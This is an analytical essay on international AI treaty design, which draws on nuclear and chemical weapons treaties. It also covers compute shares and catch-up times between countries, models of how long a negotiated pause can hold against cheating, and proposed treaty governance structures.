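France and China were unlikely to join the 1963 test ban treaty soon, and the negotiators chose not to wait for them. France went on testing in the air until 1974 and China until 1980. Together they carried out roughly sixty atmospheric tests after 1963, compared with more than four hundred by the United States and the Soviet Union before the treaty. The risk from radioactive fallout is roughly the sum of the risks from each country's tests, so a treaty without France and China still removed most of it. Koplow notes that an entry-into-force clause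 like the later test ban's would have let France, China, North Korea, Vietnam and Zaire keep the 1963 treaty out of force to this day.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty did little to limit the development of nuclear weapons. China held its first nuclear test in October 1964, a year after the treaty took effect, and the three founding powers kept improving their weapons through underground tests.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more states, could take effect only after the same three powers and forty other states had ratified it. The three had little to give up, because the treaty let them keep their weapons. Restraint mattered most among states that could build a bomb but hadn't, and the clause didn't name any of them. Many were slow to join. West Germany joined in 1975, Japan in 1976, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. France and China, which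 already had the bomb, waited until 1992.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three now have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. The UN doesn't recognise that withdrawal as legitimate, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), but North Korea has still built a nuclear arsenal.

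Most of the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970 has happened outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United States and Russia, both members, hold most of the weapons. A stricter entry-into-force clause would hardly have helped with either problem. If the treaty had required India and Pakistan to ratify before it took effect, they could have kept it from binding Japan, Germany and everyone else. A stricter clause would also have done nothing about the American and Soviet arsenals, which the treaty allowed.

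Of the treaties in this section, the Washington Naval Treaty comes closest to a club of leading states. It capped the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and took effect in August 1923, once all five had ratified it. There was no serious rival outside the treaty, partly because the peace treaty after the First World War already restricted Germany's navy. All five governments also wanted to save money, so requiring all of them to ratify delayed the treaty by only 18 months.

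The treaty's problems came from its own members. They built more cruisers, whose numbers the treaty didn't limit. Japan, which had accepted three tons of battleship for every five that the United States and Britain could each have, came to resent the ratio. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice, and under the treaty's terms one member's withdrawal ended the limits for all. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, continued without the United States. Ending the limits for everyone suits a treaty in which each member's restraint depends on its rivals', but it also lets the least satisfied member decide how long the treaty lasts. The real cause of the break was Japan's ambitions in Asia, which no participation rule could have removed.

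### Starting with any 65

The Chemical Weapons Convention nearly took effect without either of the two largest owners of chemical weapons, as the test-ban negotiators had feared. When the 65th country ratified it in October 1996, setting it to take effect the following April, neither the United States nor Russia had ratified.

The approaching date put pressure on the United States to ratify. Members would set up the inspection system and restrict trade in some chemicals with outsiders, so the American chemical industry lobbied for ratification. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect, and Russia followed in November. A hesitant state that stays out of the chemical treaty can't stop the others from starting without it, but by staying out of the test ban it can keep the ban from taking effect and keep everything it had before.

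The clause does not deserve all the credit, because both powers had already decided that they could do without most of their chemical weapons and had signed an agreement with each other in 1990 to destroy them. The US military and Senate valued nuclear weapons far more highly, so a deadline might not have persuaded them. By 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stocks. However, the worst known breach since the treaty began was by a member, Syria, which joined in 2013. International investigators found that its air force used chemical weapons after it joined.

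### Letting each state waive the condition

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean, set a very high threshold but let each state waive it for itself. By default, the treaty would take effect only when every state in the region had ratified it and the outside powers concerned had ratified two protocols. Under Article 28, a state that waived these conditions was bound at once, along with every other state that had done so, while a state that ratified without waiving them was bound only when they had all been met.

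The device came from a compromise between Mexico and Brazil over how strict the condition should be. Within eight years the treaty was in force for about three-quarters of the eligible states. Among the rest, Brazil and Chile had ratified but kept the condition, Argentina had signed but not ratified, and Cuba had done neither. Argentina, Brazil and Chile joined fully in 1994, and Cuba, the last eligible state, joined in 2002.

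Throughout that time, most of the danger lay with the holdouts, Argentina and Brazil, because they had the region's most advanced nuclear programmes. The waiver let the willing states begin without them, but it didn't bring them in. They joined after both had returned to civilian rule and agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Still, they had never been able to hold up the treaty for the other states, and it was there for them to join.

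Test-ban negotiators considered a similar waiver and left it out. Koplow proposes adding it through a second treaty, which would copy the test ban except for its entry-into-force clause. Each state could then choose to be bound immediately, to wait a year and see who else joined, or to keep the original condition that all 44 states ratify. The United States could decide to wait for Russia and China, for example, but not for North Korea. The Law of the Sea Convention provides a precedent. In 1994 governments used a separate agreement to change its rules on deep-sea mining, after dozens of states had ratified the convention but before it was in force.

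This would free the willing states from the 44-state veto and let them start inspecting each other. It wouldn't give the United States or China any new reason to stop wanting the option to test.

### Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfair?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons and bars all other members from having them. Each of the five can also block any amendment. India has long rejected the treaty as discriminatory, and the treaty does favor states that built the bomb early.

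Defenders of the treaty reply that the inequality already existed in 1968. The five were not going to disarm, so the realistic alternative was more nuclear-armed states, and non-nuclear states had a great deal to lose from that. A country without the bomb benefits when its neighbours promise not to build one. The treaty also protects members' access to civilian nuclear technology and commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1995 the members could have extended the treaty for only a limited time, but they agreed by consensus to extend it indefinitely.

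The reply is a convincing reason to have signed in 1968, but a less convincing reason for the two classes to last forever. Koplow describes a complete test ban as what the non-nuclear members expected in return for their promise, and three of the five nuclear powers still haven't met that expectation. The American and Russian stockpiles did fall from more than 60,000 weapons in 1986 to fewer than 10,000 by 2017, which is some progress toward disarmament.

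Only North Korea has left the NPT, despite resentment of its two classes of member. Members do struggle to agree on anything new. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences all ended in deadlock, and attributes each failure to a regional dispute, most recently over Iran, rather than to the division between members. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, and in November its members of parliament were debating withdrawal, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). A state seems more likely to leave because it fears for its security than because it finds the treaty unfair.

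### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear treaties have had time to add members. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could go 22 years without France and China, and Tlatelolco even longer without Argentina and Brazil, because building a bomb is slow and difficult. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. A state that was no threat when an AI treaty opened for signature could become one before the treaty had enough ratifications to enter into force.

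After thirty years, the list of states that must ratify the nuclear test ban treaty before it takes effect still includes all nine nuclear-armed states. A list of the states that matter for AI could be out of date within a few years.

The nuclear test ban can be useful without being in force, partly because a state that set off a large explosion would almost certainly be caught. Satellites may be able to find a big data centre, but they can't show whether its owner is training a forbidden system inside. An AI treaty that never took effect would therefore be less likely to create a norm that states trusted.

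Holdouts may also matter more for AI than for nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel have had nuclear weapons for decades without using them in war, and their governments would have to decide to use them. A developer could lose control of an advanced AI system without anyone deciding to cause harm, and threats of retaliation do little to prevent an accident. The world's experience with a few nuclear holdouts is therefore weak evidence that it could live with one AI holdout.

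States also give up more when they limit AI. Finke observes that AI poses a catastrophic risk, as nuclear weapons do, but that limiting it requires economic sacrifice, as environmental rules do. Most states could renounce nuclear weapons without becoming poorer, whereas limiting AI might reduce their growth as well as their military power.

An AI treaty could be unfair to the leading states or to everyone else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty put the main burden on states without nuclear weapons. An AI treaty that stopped the leading states from building more powerful systems would put most of the burden on them, and other countries would have much less to complain about. If the leading states kept building and only prevented others from catching up, India's objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty would apply in full, and the excluded states would be giving up an industry as well as a weapon.

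## Which states could create most of the AI risk, and for how long?

A small club can remove most of the danger only while few states can build the most dangerous systems. At the end of 2026, only the United States and China are at or near the frontier, but several other countries could reach today's frontier within a few years.

### Two countries at the frontier

Developers train and run advanced AI on specialised chips, so a country's share of those chips is a rough guide to what it could build. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from customs records in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Parrack, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, puts the American advantage at about nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*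 (2026). Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

China's models are much closer to America's than these ratios suggest. Wang thinks American laboratories lead by six to nine months, and Finke assumes about seven. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine months as Chinese laboratories face export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers). The lag is short partly because the gap in computing power is smaller between laboratories than between the countries. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart.

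China is far behind in hardware, as its largest data centres show. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia from the number of chips that the cooling units visible in satellite images could cool. The estimate is equivalent to 81,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit), with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Only two other Chinese sites seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

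Satellites can't find every AI chip, though. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is eight times Horinger's computing power and roughly a third of China's total AI computing power. A treaty that relied on declared chips could miss many smuggled ones.

### Who comes third?

After the United States and China, there is no obvious third state. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the European Union's share of the world's frontier computing power at less than 5% and the combined share of all the remaining countries at about 5%. Poleg charts the computing power used to train frontier models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

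On hardware alone, the EU might not be far behind China, since it has up to 5% of the total and China has 10% to 15%. But the EU's share is spread over 27 countries, and China also has developers who have already trained models close to the frontier. That experience is harder to measure than chips. A rich state that bought enough chips and hired a few hundred people with such experience might climb the ranking faster than its present share suggests. Construction wouldn't delay it for long, since the fastest planned build for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, according to Finke.

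### States that matter without training frontier models

Some states are unlikely to build frontier AI soon but help decide who can. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Epoch AI tracks three critical inputs to these chips: TSMC's most advanced silicon wafers, TSMC's packaging (which joins the parts of a chip together) and high-bandwidth memory. South Korean companies make most of that memory. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies supply other equipment and materials. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) describes the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as a bloc with enormous advantages in chip design, equipment and high-end manufacturing. An agreement between only the United States and China would leave out most of the states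 in this supply chain, and the two might need their help to deny chips to outsiders.

Other countries matter because they host data centres. According to Stanford HAI, the United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Gulf states are using their energy and capital to attract developers, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists Australia, Malaysia and Japan among the countries where companies plan large sites.

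A country that hosts a data centre doesn't necessarily control what happens inside it. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so the American government may be able to regulate a data centre in the Gulf through its owner. The host government could still refuse to admit inspectors, or seize the site. American chips can also run other countries' AI. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American hardware helps Chinese models to spread.

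The largest group is states where someone could modify a downloaded model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can retrain the model for a new purpose or remove its safeguards, using a tiny fraction of the resources that the original training took. The best of these models are Chinese, so they too are only months behind the best American models.

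Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, took about four and five times that much. The agreement could stop developers from training more models like these, but it couldn't recall the existing copies. To control what people do with those copies, governments would have to monitor quite small groups of chips. The draft would ban unmonitored clusters larger than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, and clusters of that size could be in almost any country.

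Downloadable models therefore limit what a small club can achieve. The United States and China could agree not to publish the weights of their next models, and for now that would stop most dangerous releases. But the agreement couldn't protect anyone from models already released. This gap may be tolerable if the danger comes mainly from the most advanced systems, but if older models are dangerous too, nearly every state has to be involved.

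### How quickly could other states catch up?

Better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. A common estimate is that it falls about threefold a year. Suppose a state has only 1/G of the computing power that some dangerous system requires today. If the requirement falls by a factor m each year and the state's computing power grows by a factor c, the state can build the system after

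years = ln G ÷ ln(m × c)

A state with a hundredth of the necessary computing power makes up the shortfall in about 4.2 years through better methods alone, or in 2.6 years if its computing power also doubles every year.

| Share of the necessary computing power today | Better methods alone | Computing power also doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| One hundredth | 4.2 years | 2.6 years |
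| One thousandth | 6.3 years | 3.9 years |

Being ten times further behind in hardware delays a state by only another year or two, so a large gap causes less delay than it seems to.

The threefold figure fits two newer estimates reasonably well. If a Chinese laboratory has 1/3.5 of an American laboratory's computing power and doubles its own every year, the formula gives a lag of about eight months, within Wang's range of six to nine. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years, and the formula gives 1.3 years. These are loose checks, because a short lag could also come from copying or smuggled chips. Through better methods alone, the state with a hundredth of the computing power would need 6.6 years if the true rate is twofold a year, or 2.9 years if it is fivefold.

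Assuming that a state's computing power doubles every year may also be too cautious. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Stanford HAI reports that the world's total AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so a state that only doubled its own each year would have a shrinking share. At the world's growth rate, a state would have a hundred times its current computing power in about four years.

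The European Union has perhaps a fifteenth of the computing power of the United States. If its members pooled their computing power and relied only on better methods, in about two and a half years they could match what the United States can build today. If they also doubled their hardware every year, they could do it in about a year and a half. Scher and colleagues expect that a pact between the United States and China without global enforcement would fail when the next state caught up, "likely in a couple of years".

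These times are for reaching today's frontier, which will have advanced if the leaders keep building. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI systems do more of the research, so smaller states could fall further behind. That gap would offer little protection if today's leading systems, or slightly better ones, were already dangerous enough. A treaty that halts the leaders also stops the frontier from advancing, so the time other states need to reach it is how long the treaty has before it needs more members.

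### Why a pause gets harder to keep

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan studies how this problem affects two countries that have both agreed to pause. The follower in the model is six months behind. It advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, and the learning closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month. At first this supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks and the follower has less and less left to copy. In the simplest version, where the follower's own research has a constant speed a,

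catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is now the gap in capability and δ the share of it that copying closes each month. In the full model, in which research speeds up over time, the follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, twice its original lag.

Growing computing power would make that less reassuring for a pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months even while both countries keep the agreement, because they go on installing chips for other uses. A follower that secretly resumed research would need only 8.6 months to catch up after one year of honest restraint, and 5.7 months after two. The visible gap between the two countries' models would be unchanged, because neither country's models improved during the pause, but the leader would have much less time to discover the cheating and respond.

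Gan then asks whether the two countries would still want the agreement. In the main example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If inspectors find out in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%, because the cheater then gets an average of 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as if both pause.

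As the time to catch a cheat shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance of success, which costs more. Neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from pausing. In the example, that pays for enough inspection only if inspectors have at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on the countries can't sustain cooperation.

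| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is sustainable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never sustainable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never sustainable |

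Shared safety research makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. The last row shows why adding nearly equal members is risky. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, and relies on its own research, catches up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for inspections at this price.

The dates are not very reliable. Gan says the values the countries place on survival and strategic control aren't based on evidence, and the cost of inspections is also illustrative. The example assumes milder risks than the AI Futures Project scenario used in the rest of the model. With that scenario's risks, cooperation is sustainable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't restart it even after catching the follower cheating, so threatening to restart wouldn't deter the follower.

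Even with these changes, the time to respond still shrinks, because any growth in computing power during a pause shortens it. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which is a fourfold increase each year. Stanford HAI reports somewhat slower growth, 3.3-fold a year, so the real decline in response time might be slower. In the model, the decline would stop if the treaty froze the stock of chips as well as the research.

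States outside the treaty are a harder case than a follower that joins and cheats. They do not need to hide their research, and inspectors have no right to visit them. Even if the members saw one openly approaching the frontier, they would still have to choose between stopping it and ending their own pause.

### What would slow the spread?

A halt at the frontier would slow the other states down. Much of the threefold yearly gain probably comes from the leading laboratories, whose methods others then learn. If a halt cut the gain to 1.5-fold, a state with a hundredth of the necessary computing power would need more than 11 years to catch up through better methods alone, or 4.2 years if it also doubled its computing power every year. The members would have to stop the research as well as the large training runs, because new methods would otherwise keep reducing the computation needed. Scher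 and colleagues propose restrictions on both. Methods that researchers have already published would remain available.

Better secrecy would also lengthen the lead. When Gan halves the rate at which the follower learns from the leader, the follower's catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9, whereas halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it only to 13.3. Theft could have a much larger effect than either. Parrack points out that a rival that stole a model's weights could erase most of the American lead overnight, and that American laboratories aren't on course to secure themselves against a foreign government. A third state could also steal weights and so gain a frontier model without training one.

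A lack of chips probably slows other states more than anything else. China has a large chip industry and strong reasons to expand it, yet *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia this year. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output would then be around 1% of Nvidia's. Most of the states that might come third have no comparable industry and would have to buy nearly all their chips from abroad, so how soon they reach the frontier depends heavily on who will sell to them.

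## Would an agreement between a few leading states be enough?

For now, an agreement between the United States and China would cover the only two states at or near the frontier of AI. Most detailed proposals for an AI treaty depend on both of them joining. The proposals differ over who else should join at the start and who should be in charge afterwards.

### One treaty, two ways of running it

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that warns about superintelligence, want every country to join their proposed agreement. The United States and China would control it through an executive council, to which they could add members later. Scher and colleagues argue that these two countries lead in AI and that no agreement could work without them. They expect nearly every other state to join a coalition led by both, with sanctions for the most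 reluctant. The plan needs these other states because Scher and colleagues think a pact between the two without global enforcement would fail within a couple of years.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same limits on AI but spreads control much more widely. Every member has one vote in a conference that meets at least once a year and elects ten of the fifteen council members. The other five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France.

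| | Council of two | Council of fifteen |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the training limits | Both must agree | A majority of those voting |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Both must agree | A majority of the council |
| Approving a medium-sized training run | Inspectors from both countries, in writing | The treaty's own agency |
| Amending the treaty | Both must agree, and other members have no vote | Any member can block it |
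| Paying for the treaty's staff | Council members | All members |

As written, the two-state draft would let either country veto an inspection of its own suspected sites. Each country's intelligence services could still monitor the other, and the draft forbids members to hide their activities from that monitoring. But a veto when suspicion was highest could easily end the agreement.

The fifteen-member council has the opposite problem, since it could overrule both the United States and China, the two states that matter most. Only ten members have to be present, and a majority of those voting can change the training limits, so six votes might be enough. The ten elected members could loosen the limits with no permanent member present. The United States and China would be unlikely to sign a treaty that allowed this.

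The permanent seats are also a poor fit for AI. Russia would have one despite having no frontier developer, while the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies supply the chip industry, would have to win election. Taiwan would have no seat on either council. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement that covers Taiwan's nuclear technology. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets international inspectors into its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

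### Starting with a few dozen states

Finke imagines an agreement among 33 states, made up of China and the members of NATO, the military alliance led by the United States. Finke makes this deliberately pessimistic assumption to examine whether an agreement could survive if some weaker states stayed out, but thinks it more likely that every state able to host frontier development would sign, because the members would press the others to join.

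NATO includes the Netherlands, which produces chipmaking machines, and the countries where most of Europe's AI developers are based. It doesn't include Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India or the Gulf states. China might also object to joining an agreement with NATO's 32 members. If each of the 33 states had one vote, China would face 32 allied governments, so it would probably insist on a veto or on bringing in friendly states.

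The Vienna Convention sometimes allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks one of the likelier ways to meet that test is for an outsider to gain a realistic chance of overtaking the treaty's members. That argument would be awkward, because the rule covers only changes the parties didn't foresee, and people who write about AI treaties regularly anticipate this one. A treaty with few members would do better to state what happens if an outsider catches up.

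Scholefield and colleagues don't list the members of their proposed treaty, but say it would need the United States and China to be effective. It would allow frontier development under supervision. Developers above a certain scale would be audited, and national AI safety institutes could have a project paused if they found the risk unacceptable. An institute may be able to examine only its own country's models in full, so members would have to trust each other's results, which is hard even between allies. When they wrote in 2025, China had no official national institute, and five Chinese organisations shared the work.

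Middle powers such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands could instead agree on limits among themselves and then press the United States and China to accept them. Their own restraint would remove little of the danger. In the earlier example of five states, a treaty between the three least dangerous would lower the total risk from 37.3% to 32% if the risks were independent, and wouldn't lower it at all if the danger depended only on the most advanced state.

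The middle powers do have leverage, since neither superpower can easily replace Dutch chipmaking machines or Korean memory chips. Using it would be a large risk, because several of them would be threatening the United States, which they depend on for their defence. A middle-power coalition might be more useful for working out inspection methods and common positions before the superpowers are ready to negotiate. It would then have willing members and a text to offer.

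### The case for including everyone from the start

About four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. If an American or Chinese developer lost control of a superintelligent system, those people would suffer as much as anyone, although their governments would have had no say in whether to build it. Finke also notes that the important risks threaten all of humanity, not only the states developing AI. This is a good argument for giving other governments a say in how much risk is acceptable. Because the two leading states would get most of the profits, they could reasonably agree on a level of risk that everyone else would find far too high.

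Wide membership could also spread the benefits of AI. Scholefield and colleagues review a proposal by Cass-Beggs and others for a convention that would share the gains from AI, address its dangers, and aim for decisions the whole world could regard as legitimate. States with no advanced AI industry have little to gain from a treaty that only prohibits things, but access to safe systems would give them a reason to join. Some leading states might also favor sharing access, because it would bring their companies new customers.

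Legitimacy may also affect enforcement. An agreement that covers small clusters of chips needs police and customs officers in nearly every country to look for them, and governments may try harder to enforce rules they helped write. The nuclear record supports this argument only modestly. India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but well over a hundred other states accepted the treaty's unequal terms.

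Including every state would make the agenda much longer. Many governments worry more about unemployment and inequality than about losing control of AI, and they could fairly ask why a treaty on AI ignored both. Scholefield and colleagues leave unemployment and inequality out of their review because the proposals they cover don't directly apply to those problems, but negotiators seeking a universal treaty probably couldn't leave them out.

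### Speed against the danger from latecomers

Two governments can reach agreement more easily than 193, but part of that advantage depends on the voting rule. Suppose each member has a 95% chance of approving any proposed change, independently of the others. If approval has to be unanimous, a group of two would pass the change 90% of the time, a group of 15 46% of the time, a group of 33 18% of the time, and a group of 193 almost never. Governments influence one another, so the real figures would be less extreme, but large groups that require unanimity do get stuck.

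With majority voting, the fifteen would approve the change almost every time. A wide treaty can therefore adapt quickly once it is in force, if its members are willing to be outvoted. Majority voting does not help before then, because a majority cannot ratify the treaty for a reluctant state.

Members also have to agree on why they are limiting AI. Finke points out that the reason determines when they can relax the limits. A breakthrough in safety research might satisfy a government that fears losing control of AI, but it would not satisfy one that fears mass unemployment. Each extra member can bring another reason to keep or lift the limits.

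Whether a quick pact between the leading states is better than a slow universal treaty depends on how long the treaty takes. In an invented example, the two leading states together have a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe in each year without limits. The other states pose no danger for the first two years, then add a separate 4% a year until they join an agreement. The two leading states need one year to agree on a pact.

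| Agreement | Chance of catastrophe over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Pact of two after one year, never extended | 31% |
| Universal treaty after three years | 15% |
| Universal treaty after five years | 28% |
| Universal treaty after eight years | 44% |
| Pact of two after one year, universal treaty after five | 15% |

On these numbers, a universal treaty is better than a pact that never adds members, provided governments conclude the treaty within about five and a half years. They took nearly two decades to agree on the text of the High Seas Treaty. The pact would compare better with the treaty if other states took longer to catch up, and a halt in frontier development should make that more likely.

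The last row assumes that a pact doesn't delay the universal treaty. A pact might speed up the treaty, because the two most powerful states would have a strong interest in recruiting the rest, or slow it down, if other governments resented an agreement made without them and refused to join on its terms. The case for starting with two states depends heavily on which effect is larger, and nobody has good evidence on this for AI.

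### Deep limits or many members?

Supporters of a small club often expect it to set stricter limits, because fewer governments have to accept them. This advantage is smaller for AI than for climate change, because most states have no company that trains models with anywhere near the 10²⁴ operations at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. The ban would restrict almost nothing these states do today, although it would prevent them from building such models later.

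It would be harder to persuade countries to accept the monitoring. Under the same draft, each member would have to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s on its territory, move the chips to declared sites, admit inspectors and outlaw some kinds of research. A country with no frontier developer might well object to imposing these rules on its universities.

One answer is to start with lighter obligations. Maas and Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, favour a framework convention, in which states first agree on broad aims and institutions and then add detailed rules in separate protocols. Obligations can be strict where governments agree and scientists are confident, and vaguer elsewhere.

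The second step can take many years. The UN's framework convention on climate took effect in 1994, but the first binding limits on emissions, in the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005. Maas and Villalobos propose listing the likely protocols in the AI convention itself, with timelines for negotiating them. Deadlines might help, but a state that dislikes a protocol can still refuse to ratify it. When a danger could arrive within a few years, relying on a framework convention would be safe only if the leading states separately accepted firm limits sooner.

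Members don't all need the same duties. Every state could accept the lighter ones, promising not to exceed the cap and to report large shipments of chips. Only states with big data centres, where the danger is greatest, would also have to accept permanent inspectors.

### Would it be a cartel?

Other countries could reasonably suspect that a treaty run by the two leading AI powers would protect those powers' companies, and the two-state draft gives them some grounds. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve in writing any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s could reach the lower figure in about a week, so the rule could easily apply to a French university or a small Indian company. The applicant would hand over its code and let the coalition's staff examine its data. The staff would then share information about the project with both governments,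 whose companies might compete with the applicant.

The fifteen-member version is gentler. A project counts as approved if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that deadline. The agency doesn't share information about declared projects with governments unless it finds a violation.

A halt would also preserve the leaders' commercial advantage. Companies could keep using the models they had already trained, so American and Chinese companies would still own the most capable systems, and nobody else could legally build systems to match them. An ordinary cartel similarly stops newcomers from competing with its members.

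But unlike an ordinary cartel, the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would stop its members from developing their most valuable product. American companies would lose the most from a halt, and Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. The agreement would also limit its most powerful members as strictly as anyone else, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

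The charge is therefore fair when applied to the permissions and the existing models, but much less fair when applied to the cap itself. The two powers could answer most of it without giving up control of the cap. They could keep a veto over any loosening of the limits, let a neutral agency decide on other countries' medium-sized projects, and promise every member access to existing models on the same terms as their own citizens. If they refused all of this, other governments would have good reason to doubt that safety was the main purpose.

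### Would members want to keep others out?

Members of a treaty can have reasons to turn newcomers away, although the usual worry is free riding. *Strategic incentives for climate geoengineering coalitions to exclude broad participation* (Ricke, Moreno-Cruz and Caldeira, 2013) models groups of states that cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. The cooling affects regions differently, so states want different amounts of it. Each new member may pull the group's choice away from what the existing members prefer, so existing members do best in a coalition that is only just powerful enough to act.

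A country left out of a geoengineering coalition has to live with the temperature the coalition chooses, but a leading AI state left out of an AI treaty can undo what the members decided by continuing to build. Members who want strict limits would therefore rather have that state inside, even if it argues for looser ones.

The geoengineering result fits better for states that couldn't build dangerous systems soon. Their absence does little immediate harm and their votes could change the limits, so members would have reason to accept their restraint but deny them any influence. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with this structure, with membership open to all and a council of two, although they justify it by the need for quick decisions.

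Sharing benefits gives members another reason to exclude other states. Several proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review include a joint international laboratory, which would be the only place where developers could build AI above a certain scale. Suppose such a laboratory earned 100 and split the money equally between two members, giving each 50. Admitting a third would reduce each founder's share by 16.7, so the founders should admit it only if each valued its restraint at more than that. If the laboratory already had ten members, admitting an eleventh would reduce each member's share by only 0.9.

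The first few additions are therefore the hardest, but the third and fourth most capable states are the ones a club of two would most need to recruit. Founders could avoid this problem by promising future members a fixed share of the profits before the laboratory earns any, because giving up profits they were already receiving would be much harder.

Protecting secrets can be another reason to keep the club small. Inspectors learn things about data centres and training methods that companies would pay to know, and each new government with access to their reports is another possible source of leaks. Here too, the members could let a state join the treaty without giving it access to all sensitive information. Scher and colleagues would let the council invite selected states to its discussions and show them the sensitive information they needed.

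### People who doubt any pact

Some researchers think governments have no realistic prospect of agreeing on a treaty soon, whatever its membership. Scholefield et al. cite Klein and Patrick, and Roberts et al., who point to economic and military rivalry, the different approaches of the United States, China and the European Union, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify a treaty. They would rather strengthen the existing mix of UN bodies, standards organisations, summits and voluntary declarations, each of which involves different states.

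A voluntary declaration could do a lot of good where each country's efforts help independently of the others, as with standards for testing or reporting accidents. It does much less for two rivals who would each stop only if the other did, because it gives neither a way to check that the other has stopped. Klein and Patrick hope such declarations will lead to binding agreements later, which is possible but takes time.

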